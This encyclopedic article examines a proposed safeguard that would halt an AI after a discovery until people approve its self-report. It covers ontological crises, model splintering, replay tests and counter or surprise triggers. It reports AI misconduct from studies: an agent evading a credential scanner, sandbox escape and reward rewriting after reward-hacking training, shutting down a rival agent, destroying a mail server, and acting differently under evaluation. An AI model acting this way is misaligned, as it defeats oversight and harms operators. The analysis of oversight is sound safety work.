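# Human approval of an advanced AI's self-reported discoveries before it resumes independent action

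## What would the approval gate do?

Human approval of AI discoveries is a proposed safeguard for advanced AI. An AI system that forms a new theory, or otherwise changes its understanding of the world, would stop what it is doing and report the change. People would review the report, and the system would regain its computing power and freedom to act only if they approved. The proposal concerns AI agents, which are systems that pursue a task over many steps with little human direction between steps. They are now usually built around a large language model, and they act by running programs, searching the web, sending messages or operating equipment.

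In 2001, before such agents existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed "controlled ascent", in which a self-improving AI would slow down and wait when its changes outpaced human checking. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, Schulman (2023) wanted AI systems to get approval before any consequential action from a person who understood the reasons for it. Only parts of the full safeguard exist in practice. In 2026, expert panels did something like one part, the checking of results, when they reviewed AI work in physics, mathematics and cryptography.

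### From discovery to resumption

A discovery changes the AI's *world model*, the representation of how the world works that it uses to predict the results of actions. Writers on AI often use the phrase more narrowly. Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who defines a world model as a stable, updatable internal representation of the things in some part of the world, similar to a physics engine (the software that works out how objects move in a video game). Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes a version that keeps several hypotheses at once and gives each a probability, so that a question about a risky action gets several answers and their odds. Worden objects that most such definitions cover only the physical world, while the unforeseen effects of an AI's actions also fall on people and institutions. The wider sense is the right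 one for the gate, because an AI that works out a new way to predict how bank customers respond to a rumour has changed its world model as much as one that works out something new about metals.

Bengio has in mind a world model that engineers deliberately build as a separate component. In today's language models, any world model is spread across billions of numerical weights, and Worden argues that nobody can form a usable theory of what those weights do. Even if that is too pessimistic, reviewers cannot currently open a model and read off its new beliefs. Some of the changes may be easier to find, because agents keep notes that people can read. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes memory stores outside the model that carry facts and past results from one session to the next. For the rest, reviewers depend heavily on the AI's *self-report*, its account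 of what it has discovered and what has changed in its world model.

A *discovery*, in this setting, is a new theory, result or method that the AI reaches and that its world model did not contain before. It need not be new to science. That takes in a great deal, most of it trivial, so the gate also needs a *trigger*: the condition that makes the AI stop and report. The *approval gate* itself is the point at which the work stops until an authorised person permits it to go on. Put together, the arrangement is a loop:

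1. The AI works on its task with the permissions it has.
2. The trigger fires. Either the AI notices that its world model has changed in a way that counts, or a separate monitor does.
3. The AI stops. It loses the use of its tools, and its computing power drops to whatever the review requires.
4. It writes its self-report.
5. People review the report, along with any other evidence they can get.
6. They approve, refuse or restrict *resumption*, meaning the return of computing power, tools and freedom to act. If the AI resumes, it is back at the first step with a different world model.

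*Independent action* means whatever the AI does through its tools, accounts and equipment without a person approving it beforehand. The gate would suspend this, which is the familiar part of the stop, and would also treat computing power as a permission that can be restricted. A model cannot plan or write anything unless processors run it, so whoever controls the processors can stop it from thinking as well as acting. Developers already ration computing power. Zhou and colleagues describe how the harness, the software around a model that feeds it information and carries out its actions, sets maximum step counts, cost ceilings and time limits. Those limits exist mostly to keep an agent from repeating itself at its owner's expense. The gate would use them to cut the AI's computing power to almost nothing when the trigger fires, leaving enough for it to answer the reviewers' questions.

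The verdicts in the last step resemble the options at an ordinary checkpoint. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), a work on agents in regulated industries, says the person there can approve and continue, reject and abort, or correct the agent's output before the work proceeds. A reviewer can correct a draft or a file, but it is much less clear how they would correct a belief. The loop therefore uses restriction instead of correction, so the AI keeps the belief but loses some of the means to act on it. After a refusal, the AI could stay off, or its operators could go back to a copy they saved before the discovery.

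### An invented example: the chemistry laboratory

Suppose an AI runs a chemistry laboratory. A company has given it robot arms, a stock of reagents, a purchasing account and a month to find a cheaper protective coating for steel. According to its world model, compounds of a certain class are inert at room temperature, so the AI uses them as filler.

One night a batch hardens in an hour instead of the expected day. The AI repeats the run, varying the light, temperature and filler, and concludes that the compounds, which were thought to be inert, speed up a whole family of reactions under ordinary lamps. It also concludes that they could replace the most expensive step in making the coating and, according to the new theory, a step in many other processes, some unrelated to steel.

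With the gate in place, the AI stops there. The robot arms park, the purchasing account closes, and the AI writes down what its world model predicted, what it observed, what it now predicts and what the change would let it do. In the morning a chemist and some colleagues read this and decide what happens next. Without the gate, the AI orders more of the compound and carries on, and the company finds out only if the monthly summary includes it.

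### Approving a step and approving a belief

Present-day agents also ask for permission, and engineers already call this step an "approval gate". Zhou and colleagues find three common places for the human check. With approval before an action, the chemist in the laboratory would confirm each consequential run before the robot arms move. With review after an action, the chemist would look at the result of a run before the AI builds on it. Under escalation, the AI would work alone until it meets a particular warning sign, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then halt. The operator can therefore change how much autonomy the agent gets for each task or tool.

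The gate for discoveries is closest to escalation. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* recommends fixed checkpoints when people know in advance which step needs oversight, but nobody can predict when a discovery will happen. The gate also resembles the other two placements, because the review comes after the discovery and before the AI does anything further with it.

The larger difference lies in what the person judges. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is a good specimen of current practice. In its manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the agent may read files freely but stops and asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the general pattern. Software blocks the actions on a forbidden list, lets through those on a low-risk list, and sends the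 remainder to a person, with the sorting done by two properties of the action: whether anyone can undo it, and how much damage it would do if it were wrong. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts a similar rule into a formula:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau_{\text{conf}} \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B_{\text{auto}}$$

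The agent consults a person if the action's probability of success falls below a confidence threshold $\tau_{\text{conf}}$, if the action is irreversible, or if it would exceed the budget $B_{\text{auto}}$ that the agent may spend by itself.

Under that rule, the experiments that led to the laboratory's discovery pass because they used permitted reagents in permitted amounts. The AI's later order for two kilograms of a compound also passes, because the compound is cheap and can be sent back. But the order looks harmless only to someone who still thinks the compound is inert, and the formula has no term for a change in what the AI believes. A discovery may even make a pause less likely, because if the estimate of success comes from the AI's own world model, a discovery that makes the AI more confident in itself raises $p_{\text{success}}$.

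The wider guidance has the same gap. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) surveys how the big agent platforms handle human oversight and finds a shared logic, in which an agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person, and resumes only on an explicit, recorded decision. That is very nearly the loop above. But the Singapore government's framework, which the paper cites, lists only occasions for pausing that concern conduct, namely high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and boundaries set by the user. Casper and colleagues also say that people cannot approve each action on long tasks, and they would have operators relax the approvals as an agent proves reliable. But an AI's record is a poor guide just after a discovery, because the AI earned that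 record with its old world model.

Developers have started to monitor whole sessions rather than judge single steps. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to get past a credential scanner by splitting a login credential into two disguised fragments and rejoining them when the program ran. Each step could look acceptable even though nobody would have approved the full sequence, so OpenAI built a monitor that examines whole sessions and can pause them. The same model also found a better way to train a small language model and published it, despite instructions to report it only inside the company. A session monitor might catch that kind of disclosure, but it would be checking what the model does with a finding, whereas the proposed gate would stop the model at the finding, before it takes any further action.

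Anthropic has instead taken the user out of most individual approvals. Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions have by default used a second model to review actions in the user's place. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent proposes. People seem to engage more with a description of what the AI intends to do than with a single command, which is mildly encouraging for a safeguard that relies on reports. But the evidence is weak, because users may reject a plan for being clumsy, and a plan for changing software is much easier to judge than a new theory in chemistry.

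### The three questions for a reviewer

The chemist who opens the AI's report in the morning has to decide whether the discovery is correct, whether it is safe to use or publish, and whether the AI is still safe to run now that it has the discovery. The chemist could easily let one answer stand in for all three, most likely the answer about correctness, because that is the question a chemist knows how to answer.

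Confirming the result means repeating the runs, preferably elsewhere and with fresh reagents, in case a contaminant in one batch caused the effect. If the result holds up, the company has a true theory about how to speed up a family of reactions, which is as useful to someone making a poison as to someone making a coating. Confirming that the theory is correct can therefore make the question of safe use harder. Use and publication may also need separate decisions. The company might use the new process but keep the theory secret, or find that the theory is harmless to publish but the process overheats in a full-sized tank.

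None of this evaluates the AI itself. Suppose the laboratory had told it to ask a chemist before leaving reactive mixtures unattended, when both the rule's author and the AI thought these compounds were inert. After the discovery, the AI may apply the rule to them, or it may keep treating them as filler because the rule's author did. It can also use the stock on its shelves to make things it could not make before, under permissions that someone chose with its earlier abilities in mind. A reviewer learns nothing about these problems from a perfect replication of the chemistry or from a finding that the theory is safe to publish.

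The risk of publishing a discovery can also differ from the risk of letting the AI resume work. If a contaminant produced the result, the discovery is false and publishing it would probably do little more than embarrass the company, but an AI firmly convinced of it will make wrong predictions and act on them. Or the discovery may be true and dangerous even though the AI behaved impeccably, stopping work, reporting everything and leaving the compound alone. It might then be sensible to keep the report secret and let the AI resume work on other materials.

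The questions also require different expertise. Chemists can check the result, specialists in misuse and industrial accidents can judge its applications, and people who test AI systems can assess the AI's behaviour. A single signed approval would not show which questions anyone had answered, so the record should include a separate answer to each.

### The parts already in use

OpenAI has built several pieces of such a gate, mostly after something went wrong. When its long-running model misbehaved in internal use, the company paused access, added safeguards and then restored limited access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a larger pause after a security incident in July 2026. OpenAI halted its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, then reviewed each job to decide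 whether it could safely resume. However, it was responding to an incident rather than to a discovery reported by a model, and it was judging the security of each job.

Systems that treat computing power as a permission also exist. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports on Control Room, a central service at OpenAI that holds the authorisation for every research job. Before a model produces output for a job, the software that runs the model checks with the service that the job may continue. If the service breaks down, no job gets any output. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* notes that the stop works whether or not the job obeys a shutdown instruction. The stop takes effect only once a person or a monitor decides to intervene, so it could carry out the third step of the loop but not the second.

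Another existing check is a formal review that can block a model from advancing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires one before a model moves from research to employee use and another before its public release. These reviews assess a model and its safeguards at fixed stages of development, so a model could make its discovery a week after passing one.

None of these arrangements has a trigger tied to a change in the world model, or a report on that change for people to judge. The Singapore guidance also lacks both. Casper and colleagues list agents that improve themselves through experience as an open problem, because anyone assessing such an agent has to treat it as "a moving target with continuously shifting properties". They also leave out agents that work as engineered but pursue the wrong goals, a possibility a reviewer would have to rule out before letting the laboratory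 AI resume independent work.

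## Why might an AI that has changed its world model no longer be safe, and can that be tested?

People state goals and rules in words that depend on some picture of the world. A discovery can replace that picture and leave the words without a definite meaning, as happened to the laboratory's rule about reactive mixtures. Even an AI that still intends to follow the rule has to do something with the next beaker of filler, so it will settle on some reading, possibly one that the rule's author would have rejected.

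The worry is greatest with an *ontology shift*, which changes the basic categories an AI uses to describe the world rather than its beliefs within those categories. A discovery that corrects a melting point by two degrees changes only a belief, so it doesn't raise this worry.

### The corridor with an extra place

When an agent changes its world model, its goal may refer to things that the new model does not contain. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) called this an ontological crisis. He imagined an agent that knows only classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a fixed temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If the agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its model may no longer include atoms at all. The agent cannot tell which of two plans is better until it finds a way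 to restate its goal.

One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because those stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, works this way. De Blanc was unsatisfied with this approach because builders care about what happens in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

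His alternative translates the goal. Call the old model $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$, and let the utility function $U$ give a number to every state in $O_0$. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ that takes each state of the new model to a state of the old one, or to several with a probability for each. The agent then values a new state $s$ by translating it back and averaging the old values:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_{t \in O_0} \phi(t \mid s)\, U(t)$$

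The hard part is choosing $\phi$. Both models describe the same reality, so de Blanc wants the map that preserves as much of their structure as possible. He also looks for a return map $\phi^{-1}$, which need not be an exact inverse. Take a state in the new model, translate it into the old one, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the result back. The outcome should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent's sensors will show. The best pair of maps makes this sum as small as possible:

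$$\sum_x D\!\left(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi\right) + D\!\left(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi\right) + \sum_x D\!\left(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}\right) + D\!\left(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}\right)$$

Here $T^x$ holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another after action $x$, and $A$ holds the probabilities of each sensor reading in each state. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D$ measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another.

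De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four places, can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. A simple search program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements, gave this translation as the best of ten runs:

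| Place in the five-place corridor | Matching place in the four-place corridor | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) | 1 |

The agent should therefore walk to the new right end, which is what nearly anyone would have told it to do. The translation loses little of the old model. An old place, translated into the new model and back, comes out as itself at least 85% of the time. The new middle place does so only 28% of the time, because nothing in the old corridor corresponds to it.

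The example is an easy one because the agent can see the right end. Suppose the goal had been the third place from the left, which in the four-place corridor is also the second from the right. The same map sends the agent to place 4, which is still second from the right but is now fourth from the left. If the person who set the goal wanted something done at the third place from the left, the agent would do it at the fourth. The map preserves structure, which isn't enough to determine which of the two descriptions the person had in mind. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would be too slow for large models.

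### One goal becomes several

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, put this ambiguity at the centre of his own account. His term *model splintering* covers any case in which a concept or goal becomes ambiguous because another model has replaced the one that defined it. Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, writes a model as three things:

$$\mathcal{M} = \{\mathcal{F}, \mathcal{E}, Q\}$$

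$\mathcal{F}$ is a set of features, such as temperature or colour. $\mathcal{E}$ is the set of environments, the situations that the model covers. $Q$ is a probability distribution that links the features, so knowing some narrows down the others. A new model $\mathcal{M}^*$ *refines* the old one if it covers every old environment, perhaps splitting one into many, and predicts at least as well. A function $q$ maps each new environment to the old one it came from by dropping the new features.

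Armstrong's stock example is a gas. In the old model the features are pressure $P$, volume $V$, temperature $T$ and the amount of gas $n$, and the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$ with $R$ a constant, links them. One mole of gas (a fixed number of molecules) in a one-litre cylinder at 300 kelvin should have a pressure of 24.6 atmospheres, whatever the gas. The refined model uses the van der Waals equation:

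$$\left(P + \frac{a n^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

The number $b$ allows for the space the molecules take up and $a$ for their attraction to one another, and both vary from gas to gas. With the usual values, the pressure in the same cylinder should be about 24.3 atmospheres if it holds nitrogen and 22.1 if it holds carbon dioxide. The old model's single situation has become one situation per gas, and the function $q$ maps each of these back to the old one by leaving out which gas it was.

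Switching from the ideal gas law to the van der Waals equation improves an AI's predictions, but it can make the AI's goal ambiguous. Suppose a firm rewards an AI for filling one-litre cylinders with the standard charge of gas. Under the ideal gas law, a cylinder holding one mole reads 24.6 atmospheres, so nobody at the firm ever chose whether "standard charge" meant the quantity or the pressure. Under the van der Waals equation the two differ, and a carbon dioxide cylinder needs about 1.13 moles to reach 24.6 atmospheres. A supplier who bills by quantity will want one mole, while an engineer who designs valves may want 24.6 atmospheres.

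Armstrong's formalism requires any extension $R^*$ of the old reward $R$ to agree with it wherever the old model applied:

$$R^*(e^*) = R(q(e^*))$$

Both readings roughly pass if the firm has only ever filled cylinders with nitrogen. The reward *splinters* when it has more than one simple extension and those extensions disagree noticeably in the new model. New features alone do not cause splintering. For example, the goal stays as clear as before if the AI learns to distinguish one supplier's nitrogen from another's.

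That definition depends on the words "simple" and "noticeably", and Armstrong leaves both open. He needs the word "simple" because every reward has endless contrived extensions, such as rewarding every cylinder except a particular one in the corner. So somebody has to decide how simple an extension must be, and how much disagreement is too much, before anyone can say that a goal has splintered.

When an AI's world model changes, there may be no fact about what a moral concept should now mean. Armstrong asks what would have happened if Homer had programmed an ancient Greek AI to increase people's honour. In Homer's society, a good name, keeping one's word and avenging an insult went together closely enough for people to treat honour as one thing. Suppose the AI then learns that paying poets can raise a man's good name without changing how he behaves, and that feuds damage reputations more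 than they improve them. "Increase honour" could now mean at least three things: more fame, more integrity or more revenge. All three fit the examples Homer would have given, but they lead to very different societies. Unlike a question about what the gas law predicts, the question of which one Homer should have wanted can't be settled by experiment. Armstrong thinks people would have to choose, though some choices are plainly worse than others. He expects the concept of happiness to split in the same way.

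Armstrong also suggests that a splintering is a good time for an AI to be conservative or ask people for feedback, and that it should be more cautious the more its goal has splintered. This is close to the approval gate, but more selective. The AI at the gas firm could keep filling nitrogen cylinders, for which the two readings nearly agree, and leave the carbon dioxide until someone answers. Pausing only part of the work, instead of stopping everything, saves the reviewers' time for questions that only they can answer.

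AIXI, an idealised agent, considers every computable hypothesis about its inputs and shifts probability among them as evidence arrives. When the evidence starts to favour quantum physics over classical physics, it updates in the same way as when a coin lands heads. Armstrong points out that nothing in this procedure marks the change in physics as special. Even an agent that reasons well about evidence will therefore not pause at such a change unless someone builds in a comparison between its old model and its new one.

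### New means to the same goal

A discovery can also give an AI harmful ways to reach a goal that remains clear. One of Armstrong's toy cases falls between the two problems. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, he describes an AI that is rewarded for pictures labelled "happy". At first, every smiling face has "happy" written on it and every unsmiling face has "sad". Then the AI learns to change the writing and produces unsmiling faces labelled "happy". The reward is the same as before, but the AI's new ability has broken the link between the label and the smile.

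The coating laboratory is a simpler case because the discovery doesn't change what the AI's goal means. But the AI no longer has to buy some of the compounds it can use, so a person checking the purchasing account won't see an order for a hazardous one that they would have noticed before.

Writers on AI risk call the general form of this argument instrumental convergence. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) traces it to Omohundro, Bostrom, and Yudkowsky and Soares. The argument is that resources, power, self-preservation and the removal of obstacles help with almost any goal, so a capable agent will tend to pursue them whatever it ultimately wants. On this view, the more leverage a discovery gives the AI, the more dangerous it is, and a reviewer can take little reassurance from finding that the AI's goals are unchanged.

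Current models sometimes choose harmful means to ordinary ends. A Japanese trade-press report, ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, describes a controlled Anthropic experiment, designed to bring out bad conduct, in which several Claude agents shared a workspace and competed for resources and good evaluations. One agent, running Claude Mythos 5, shut down a rival. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that had promised to keep a secret for someone other than its owner. It destroyed its own mail server when it could have asked that person to change a password, and it apparently didn't grasp that its owner would lose the use of the server too.

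Neither case began with a discovery, and the mail server case is partly evidence against the worry. That agent did damage because its world model was poor, and it would probably have left the mail server alone if it had understood what depends on one. Better world models remove some dangers and create others, so treating every discovery as a threat would also hold back the discoveries that make an AI more careful.

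### The case that most discoveries are harmless

Most of what an AI learns fits into categories it already has. Armstrong places the cases on a continuum, with deep changes of ontology at one end and a car painted a new colour at the other. No one needs to approve the AI's conclusion that the repainted car is still a car. An AI that discovers a faster sorting algorithm or a stronger glue has probably learned nothing that affects what it should want.

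The classic examples also assume an agent with a single utility function written in the terms of one model, which today's language models don't have. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that a language model's values derive mostly from those of the people whose texts it learned from. These values are numerous and overlapping, and no separate module contains them. Human values are similar, and they regularly survive ontology shifts. For example, physicists who accepted quantum mechanics still wanted warm houses. A model that has learned how people use the word "reactive" may well infer the purpose of the laboratory's rule and apply it to the filler without help.

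This seems right for rules whose purpose is obvious. It helps less with honour or happiness, because people disagree about these in the human texts too. It also does little about new means, since a model can understand what people would want and still act otherwise.

Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that extensions of concepts in physics and morality have tended not to be disastrous, and he traces a fairly straight line from "all men are created equal" to votes for women. But Americans argued for 144 years between the Declaration of Independence and the Nineteenth Amendment, and an AI might extend a concept just as far in an afternoon, without anyone debating the change. Armstrong also says that no theory guarantees success or failure, so the question is one for experiment.

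*Natural Latents* (2025) makes the hopeful view more exact by giving conditions under which a concept in one model is sure to have a counterpart in another. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are two parts of what an agent observes, and $\Lambda$ is the concept. Either part alone must be enough to determine $\Lambda$, so that $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$. Once $\Lambda$ is known, the two parts must carry no further information about each other. Two scoops from a bottle of pure reagent come close to meeting both conditions. A chemist can identify the compound from either scoop, and after that, the grain size in one scoop doesn't help predict the grain size in the other. The concept of which compound it is should therefore survive a change of theory.

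But according to *Natural Latents*, such a concept does not always exist, even approximately. "Reactive" may be an example, since chemists use the word for a loose collection of behaviours that happen to occur together in the lab. The guarantee also applies to two models that make the same predictions and differ only in how they describe things, whereas a discovery changes the predictions. So the result gives some reason to expect basic physical concepts to carry over, but much less reason to expect this of the vaguer concepts people usually use to write rules.

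### Does good conduct survive further learning?

An AI can keep its concepts and still behave worse after it learns something. ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* reports that Anthropic tested one version of this in 2026. The company was worried about reward hacking, in which a model uses a loophole to earn the reward for a task without doing the task properly. It deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models had found such loopholes, or could have. In simulations, that model then tried to escape from its sandbox (a sealed test environment), attack Anthropic's internal systems and other organisations' infrastructure, and rewrite its own reward function. The same model had not behaved comparably before this training, and neither had Anthropic's released models.

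So a clean record before further learning does not prove much about conduct afterwards. For the experiment, Anthropic deliberately picked lessons that rewarded cheating, and a laboratory AI that learns some chemistry gets no such lesson. Still, the lessons came from ordinary training. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026 and reviewed them, it found reward hacking, broken tasks or faulty settings in more than 10% of them. Two months earlier, it had seen signs of reward hacking in another model and discarded three days of that model's training. The gate's operators would do much the same after refusing a discovery.

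The risk depends partly on how the AI stores its new theory. If it stores the theory in notes, its weights keep whatever training put into them, and the notes change only what the model applies it to. If the operators train the theory into the weights, they may disturb conduct that has nothing to do with the theory. An approval gate would have to deal with both cases, and a safety verdict from before the change may not cover either. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, recounts in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic argued its favourable assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. That is a reasonable way to avoid starting afresh with every release, but a discovery could take a model outside such a scope between releases.

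### Replaying old decisions

The obvious test is to have the AI make past decisions again. The operators keep a fixed set of situations, each with the instructions, notes and observations the AI had at the time. They restore the version from before the discovery, run both versions on every case with their tools disconnected, and compare the actions they choose. Language models do not always give the same answer twice, so each version needs several runs per case to distinguish real differences from chance. Reviewers then read the cases where the versions really differ.

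If the AI learned by taking notes, the old version is easy to recover because it is the same model without the new notes. After further training, the operators need a saved copy of the old weights.

Suppose the laboratory has kept 200 decisions, and the new version of the AI decides twelve of them differently from the old one. In nine, it asks a chemist before leaving a mixture with filler under the lamps overnight, which looks like a sensible consequence of the discovery. In the other three, it no longer records which lamps were on, and a reviewer would want to know why. Reviewers should expect some differences. If a discovery that changed the AI's understanding of chemistry changed none of its decisions about chemicals, they should suspect that the cases were poorly chosen.

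Replaying past cases would catch crude changes, and is probably worth doing for that alone. But it is weak where Armstrong's analysis places the danger, because every acceptable extension of a goal agrees with the old goal in the old situations. An AI that has decided to fill cylinders by the mole and one that has decided to fill them by pressure will do almost the same with nitrogen, so reviewers can't tell which they have by replaying a thousand nitrogen cylinders. The test would also miss new methods. If the AI has learned to make a hazardous compound from three materials that were never on the shelf together, no past case gives it the chance to do so.

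The operators can add invented cases that distinguish between the readings, such as a carbon dioxide cylinder, but only if they know which features no longer go together. Armstrong's work on image classification suggests that people would easily miss some. His images show one digit above another, either two zeros or two ones. Hundreds of features could decide the label, since any curve of either digit would do equally well, but people see only two, the upper digit and the lower digit. He and his colleagues built a benchmark in which the AI, once it realises that its features no longer go together, has to propose several candidates for what its reward could mean. An AI in the laboratory could draw up test cases in the same way, though the reviewers would then be relying on the AI under test to say where it should be tested.

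The AI may also recognise that the replay is a test. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes noticed they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, and that the company thinks this may happen more consistently than researchers believe. Old decisions would be easy to spot because they have old dates on them, and the AI's own notes may record how each one turned out.

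Single decisions are a narrow sample of an AI's behavior. In *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Ryan quotes the company's warning that a model may handle the first message of a conversation well and respond badly by the fifth. She also quotes its admission that calling a model safer than its predecessor means only that it scored better on tests that somebody built. Similarly, a replay of past decisions that found no differences would show only that the new version acted like the old one on the saved cases.

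Even collecting past cases for a replay set is difficult. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 records of past tests for incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems. The search found three incidents but missed a batch of records that contained a fourth. Staff found that batch only while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. A replay set drawn from the first search would have lacked one of the most useful cases in the archive.

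### Would anyone notice a rise in risk?

Replay is one of many tests a developer could run, and METR has judged how well a much larger body of evidence works. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. It rated the risk "low", up from "very low" in February. The argument rested partly on experience with earlier models. One limitation Anthropic listed was that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

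In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

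This was a fairly light review, since Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. Their doubts are consistent with Cotra (2026), who writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a company reports good scores on alignment tests, outsiders can hardly tell whether training has just taught the model to game the tests.

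METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. This reasoning is awkward for the approval gate because a discovery can remove such a limit. If a laboratory AI learns how to make a hazardous compound, a verdict that relied on its not knowing how loses its main justification, even if its results on tests of conduct stay the same.

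## What should make the AI stop and report?

A trigger can fail by not firing when the AI has learned something important, or by firing so often that people ignore it. The earliest detailed design is a counter, which Yudkowsky (2001) proposed in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* as part of *controlled ascent*. This was his plan for slowing down an AI that rewrites its own code and might quickly surpass human intelligence before anyone had finished checking its goals.

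### Counting improvements

Yudkowsky imagined a fairly primitive self-improving program similar to computer scientist Douglas Lenat's Eurisko. A few lines of ordinary code add one to a count whenever the program creates or improves a rule of thumb, successfully adjusts a parameter, or makes a discovery. On a normal day the count rises by about 1,000. In the simplest version, if the count rises by 50,000 within 24 hours, the code pages the programmers, saves the program and shuts it down. The code checks the count after every improvement, because a program on a fast machine could improve a lot in an hour.

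A more general version counts improvements since a person last validated the program. The person validates it by pressing a button to confirm that they have been watching and it still looks all right. Suppose the program doubles its pace to 2,000 improvements a day while nobody is looking. The daily counter would not trigger even after a year and 730,000 improvements, but the count since validation would reach 50,000 on day 25.

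Counting from the last validation also prevents some false alarms. If the program speeds up to 10,000 improvements an hour while the programmers are watching, a daily counter stops it after five hours. With a count that restarts at each validation, they could keep validating and let it run. They could also take a two-week holiday without triggering a stop, since fourteen normal days add only 14,000 improvements. A supervisor needs to know how far the AI has moved from the version they last examined, which a daily rate doesn't measure.

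Yudkowsky thought an immediate shutdown was too extreme, so he spread the response over several stages:

| Improvements since the last validation | Response |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | The programmers get an early notice (an optional extra) |
| 50,000 | The program stops improving itself, stays awake and calls the programmers |
| 51,000 | The program saves its state and shuts down |
| 51,050 | Separate code shuts the program down if it is still running |

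The gap of 1,000 allows for automatic learning that continues after the program has stopped trying to improve. For a moderately sophisticated AI, Yudkowsky wanted the stops at 50,000 and 51,000 to be the AI's own goals, with the emergency code as a backup in case it didn't act on them. He preferred to keep the AI awake because, if it were shut down, the programmers would have to work out what had changed and whether they could safely restart it without its help.

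He acknowledged that a count would miss a takeoff consisting entirely of better improvements rather than more of them, as well as an AI that became generally intelligent in fewer than 50,000 steps. He accepted these limitations because he estimated that the counter offered 90% of the possible benefit for 10% of the effort. That tradeoff looks much worse for the approval gate, which is meant for single discoveries. In the coating laboratory, the discovery that lamps make the filler reactive would add one to the count, as would a small adjustment to the thermostat.

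Yudkowsky expected almost every alarm to be false, meaning that no takeoff had begun. He still thought the programmers should be present for any steep climb, rather than let it happen unsupervised at 3 a.m.

The count is also harder to define for today's language models. A training step makes tiny changes to billions of numerical weights, with no clear boundary between one improvement and the next. Operators can count the entries an agent adds to its notes, but the agent may combine several findings in one entry or split a single finding across several.

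### Surprise

A trigger based on surprise fires when a measurement is very unlikely according to the AI's world model, which predicts what each measurement should show. In the laboratory, it would have fired when the first batch hardened in an hour instead of a day, before the AI had any theory of why.

Stopping for surprising results will regularly produce false alarms. Suppose the trigger fires on any result so extreme that, under the world model, results like it have a one-in-1,000 chance. A laboratory that takes 200 measurements a day will then get a false alarm about every five days, even if its world model is perfect. A one-in-a-million threshold reduces this to one false alarm in nearly fourteen years, but it also lets through results that a chemist would have found very odd. Repeating the run before stopping is a better option, because the chance of two independent one-in-1,000 flukes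 in a row is one in a million. Repetition won't filter out a broken sensor or a contaminated reagent, which will produce the same strange result again, but somebody should hear about those too.

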